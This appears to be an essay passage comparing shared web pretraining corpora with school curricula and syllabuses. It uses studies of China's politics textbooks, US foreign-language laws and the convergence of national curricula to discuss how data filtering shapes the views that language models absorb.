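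Even with a required reading list, instructors can choose which parts of a book to assign. In the comments under the U.S. Intellectual History Blog post *Hot off the Presses*, the post's author notes that Stanford's lecturers assigned only parts of most of the longer works. A former instructor at Columbia University recalls that each class had to spend at least one day on Hobbes's *Leviathan*, but instructors chose the chapters. Two Columbia students could therefore read different parts of the same book, much as two developers can draw different samples from FineWeb.

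The same post quotes Guillory's observation that oral works can't enter a syllabus until someone has written them down. Debates about which printed books to assign leave out stories that nobody printed. Web corpora are similarly limited because they don't include pages that the crawler never fetched.

### New politics textbooks in China

Guillory's argument about syllabuses is theoretical, but *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured the effects of a real curriculum. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high school politics curriculum, which the government had designed to change students' political beliefs. Each province started with a single year group, so students only a year apart in the same province studied different books. The word "election", for example, appears twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones.

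In 2013, the team surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They estimated the effect of the textbooks with the equation

$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta N_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp}$$

where *y* is the answer of student *i* from year group *c* and province *p*. The terms *γ* and *δ* absorb lasting differences between year groups and between provinces, and *ε* is everything else that affects a student's answer. *N* is 1 if the student's year group had the new books and 0 if not, so *β* is the effect of the new curriculum.

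| What the government wanted | Change in students' attitudes |
|---|---|
| More trust in officials | significant increase |
| A view of China as democratic, with caution about unlimited democracy | significant increase in both |
| More scepticism about free markets | significant increase |
| A stronger national identity that includes ethnic minorities | small increase, not significant |
| More concern for the environment | small decrease, not significant |

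Most of the significant changes were between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random student taught from the new books would be closer to the government's view than a random student taught from the old ones about 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the books had no effect. If half the students used each set of books, the difference between the sets would account for at most 1% of the variation in attitudes.

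The study also reports a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their minds among those who could have:

$$f = \frac{\beta}{1-s}$$

Here *s* is the share who would have held the view anyway, and *β* is the rise in that share. The median rate was 8%. If 60% of students would have trusted the courts under the old books, an 8% rate would raise that share to about 63%. Most of the rates Cantoni and colleagues cite for television and radio are no higher, including 3% to 8% for Fox News, but the rate for one Russian station's message against the pro-government party was 65%.

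The pattern of responses makes it less likely that students gave the answers they thought were correct. Students with either set of books most often rated local government 3 out of 5. Among those with the new books, fewer chose 1, 2 or 3, and the share choosing 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher. The low response rate of 18.6% is a bigger concern. When the team surveyed 347 students who had not replied the first time, the effects had the same direction for eight of 12 groups of questions, but the results for two were quite different.

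People's average views can also shift without people becoming more alike. Fewer than 60% of the students chose the same rating for any government body, even among those who had used the same textbook and prepared for the same kind of examination. If a book moves every reader slightly in one direction, the readers still differ as much as before. A shared corpus could similarly give many models the same lean without removing the differences between them, and a study that measures only the average lean would miss those differences.

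Text may affect models more strongly than it affects teenagers. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, a few thousand government-scripted articles made most of a Llama model's Chinese answers more favourable to the government. This result isn't strictly comparable with the textbook result, because Waight's team compared the model with its own earlier version, and nobody can compare a student with the same student taught from the other book. But the students had had some 15 years of family life, friends and other reading before they opened the textbook, while the model had seen very little Chinese.

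### German lessons and the children of immigrants

The Chinese textbooks mostly moved students in the direction the government wanted. American states had less success after the First World War, when many tried to make immigrants' children more American by controlling the language of their schools. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in the elementary grades.

In *Backlash*, Fouka (2020) found that these laws strengthened the identity they were supposed to weaken. According to the working paper (Fouka, 2016), Ohio and Indiana passed laws aimed specifically at German, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky had no language laws. Fouka used linked census and army records to follow the children of German immigrants who lived near these states' borders, and compared those young enough to be affected with older ones.

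As adults, the affected children were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children names that were more German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert.

Parents are the most likely explanation for the reaction. It was weaker, or even reversed, among children with only one German parent. It was stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population and children were therefore less likely to pick up German customs from friends. In later slides, Fouka (2023) presents data on Sunday schools and German-language church services as direct evidence that families made up for what schools had stopped teaching.

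The study examines the removal of a language, which differs from changing what textbooks teach. The laws also came out of wartime hostility to Germans, which could itself have driven families together. Comparing neighbouring states controls for hostility that was equally strong on both sides of the border, but not for hostility that was worse in the states that passed the laws.

Another study of this period, by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, examined laws that required teaching in English. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for research on institutions and organisations, these laws had almost no effect, on average, on whether immigrant children became fluent or literate in English, how long they stayed in school, or whether they served in the army during the Second World War. Literacy did improve among some children, including those whose parents couldn't read or didn't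 speak English fluently. Most of the others were apparently learning English quickly without the laws.

Both findings can be true, because Lleras-Muney and Shertzer averaged over many immigrant groups and Fouka studied one group in four states. Even among German-Americans, Fouka found no clear assimilation on average. The law gave everyone the same schooling but widened the gap between children with two German parents and children with one.

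Results from other countries are also mixed. According to Fouka, schooling in Catalan after the Franco dictatorship led people in Catalonia to identify more strongly with the region. A study in Kenya found that extra schooling under a nationalist curriculum may have strengthened girls' tribal identities. Cantoni and colleagues caution that Catalonia changed the language and content of lessons at the same time, during a period of wide political change, so the effect of the content alone is uncertain.

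A model has no family to correct what it learns from pretraining text, so a backlash like the one Fouka describes is unlikely in pretraining. But for models, as for students, the effect of common material depends on what else they learn from, and developers add different private data and post-training to the corpora they share.

### Why countries' timetables grew alike

Primary schools in very different countries teach much the same subjects, although no world ministry of education exists. Benavot and Kamens (1989), in *The curricular content of primary education in developing countries*, found surprisingly little variation between nations or regions. Schools typically spent 35% of their teaching time on language, 18% on mathematics, 9% on social science and 8% on science. In 1992, Benavot, Kamens and the sociologist John Meyer published a longer history, with data from 1920 onwards. They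 traced the modern primary curriculum to changes in the late nineteenth century, after which countries added or expanded many of the same subjects.

Their explanation is that governments copy a common idea of what a modern country's schools should teach. A newly independent state that wants other states to take it seriously sets up an education ministry, makes schooling compulsory and adopts the usual subjects. A simpler explanation, that all children need to read and count, would account for language and mathematics better than for the rest of the timetable, since a poor farming country and a rich industrial one presumably need different things from their schools.

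Filtering recipes spread in a similar way. FineWeb's builders adopted most of C4's rules and Ai2 followed DCLM's, though nobody required them to. Dataset builders have a practical reason to copy that ministries lacked, since they can check which rules raise benchmark scores.

However, the similarity between national curricula is shallower than the similarity between corpora. Two countries can each spend 9% of school time on social science and teach opposite accounts of the same war. These figures also describe official plans, which teachers may not follow. But a program applies a copied filter the same way to every page, so the copying affects the text that a model learns from.

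### The comparison point by point

| | National curriculum (England, 1988 Act) | Literary syllabus | Shared web corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | education minister | departments and lecturers | small teams at companies, universities and non-profits |
| Is it compulsory? | yes, in state-maintained schools | yes, for students on the course | no |
| Size | what pupils can learn during compulsory schooling | what students can read in a term or a year | up to trillions of words |
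| Variety of views | depends on the textbooks and teachers | works that may contradict one another | millions of writers who contradict one another |
| Order | set by key stage | set by the lecturer | mostly random, sometimes with a more selective mixture at the end |
| Purpose of tests | to assess pupils | to assess students | to choose the text, and later to assess the model |
| Who interprets the material | teachers | lecturers | nobody during pretraining |
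| Revision | when the minister decides | when the lecturer or department decides | when builders release a new version, which leaves finished models unchanged |

Most recent fully open models draw on FineWeb or DCLM, although nobody requires their developers to use either. A developer who dislikes one of these corpora can refilter it, dilute it or leave it out without asking anyone, so a common corpus lasts only as long as developers find it useful. A head teacher in a state-maintained school, by contrast, must follow the National Curriculum.

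A more serious difference is that pretraining has no teacher. A lecturer can assign a racist pamphlet in order to criticise it, and the students then learn the criticism along with the pamphlet. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the pamphlet just as it does any other text. The dataset may also include pages that criticise the pamphlet, but only if the crawler found them and the filter kept them. Post-training can teach a model to answer more carefully, but it usually works on the model's answers and doesn't go back over each document.

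Order matters less in pretraining than in school. Schools teach fractions before algebra because algebra depends on fractions. Developers mostly shuffle their text, so a model may see a graduate textbook before a children's book. The word "curriculum" originally suggested a course followed from beginning to end, and most pretraining has little set order apart from the choice of which data mixture to use at the end.

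### Contradictory text in fixed proportions

Every student who uses the new Chinese textbook reads the same warning that markets alone lead to waste and instability. A web corpus contains many pages that agree and many that don't. Ceron and colleagues found that environmental protection is the most one-sided of the eight policies in RefinedWeb, yet about a fifth of the documents that take a side oppose it. A model that predicts this text well must learn to continue both kinds of page, so it may learn arguments that a state textbook would leave out.

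Variety doesn't make a corpus neutral, because filters change how common each view is. Suppose that two opinions about housing are equally common in a crawl. Supporters of the first write 80% of their pages as essays and 20% as casual posts, while supporters of the second do the reverse. A filter that ignores opinions keeps 10% of essays and 2% of casual posts. The shares of pages that survive are

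$$\text{first view: } 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$$

$$\text{second view: } 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$$

The first view now appears on 70% of the pages. The second still appears, perhaps on millions of pages, and a model can reproduce it when asked. But if the model's defaults follow the frequencies in the text, it is more likely to offer the first view unprompted.

Nobody in this example decided that the first view deserved more space. China's government published its political aims, so Cantoni and colleagues could compare the new textbooks with those aims line by line. The political effect of a quality classifier is much harder to find, because the classifier's builders may not have intended one and can't detect it without measuring the opinions in both the text they keep and the text they remove.

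### A shared library or a shared examination

The contents of a released corpus are more like a library than a curriculum. Both contain texts that disagree, neither comes with a set of conclusions to learn, and two users can take different selections from either. But library readers choose what to read next and can stop reading a book, while a model in pretraining can't. Decisions about which texts to include and how many copies to keep therefore affect a model more than they affect a person using a library.

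The closest comparison to a filtering recipe is an examination. Schools can use different textbooks and still teach similar lessons if their pupils sit the same examination. China's reform offers some evidence of this. Every textbook change that Cantoni and colleagues studied had a counterpart in the outline for the college entrance examination. The government also wanted more class discussion and less memorising, but students under the new curriculum reported no significant change in teaching methods. Teachers and students still had a strong reason to memorise the textbook, because it helped students score well on the examination.

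Exam pressure doesn't seem to explain why students' opinions changed. Most attitudes shifted by similar amounts among science students, for whom the politics exam counted much less towards university admission. The exam probably influenced what schools taught, which then influenced the students.

For dataset builders, the common classifiers and benchmarks serve as the examination. The comparison with schools is imperfect because a model is never trained on the pages a classifier rejects, whereas a pupil who fails an examination has still read the book.

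Adding new pages to a crawl will therefore do little for a dialect or subject that the usual classifiers score low. Builders who want their corpora to differ would also need to change how they score pages, just as China's government changed the examination along with the textbooks.
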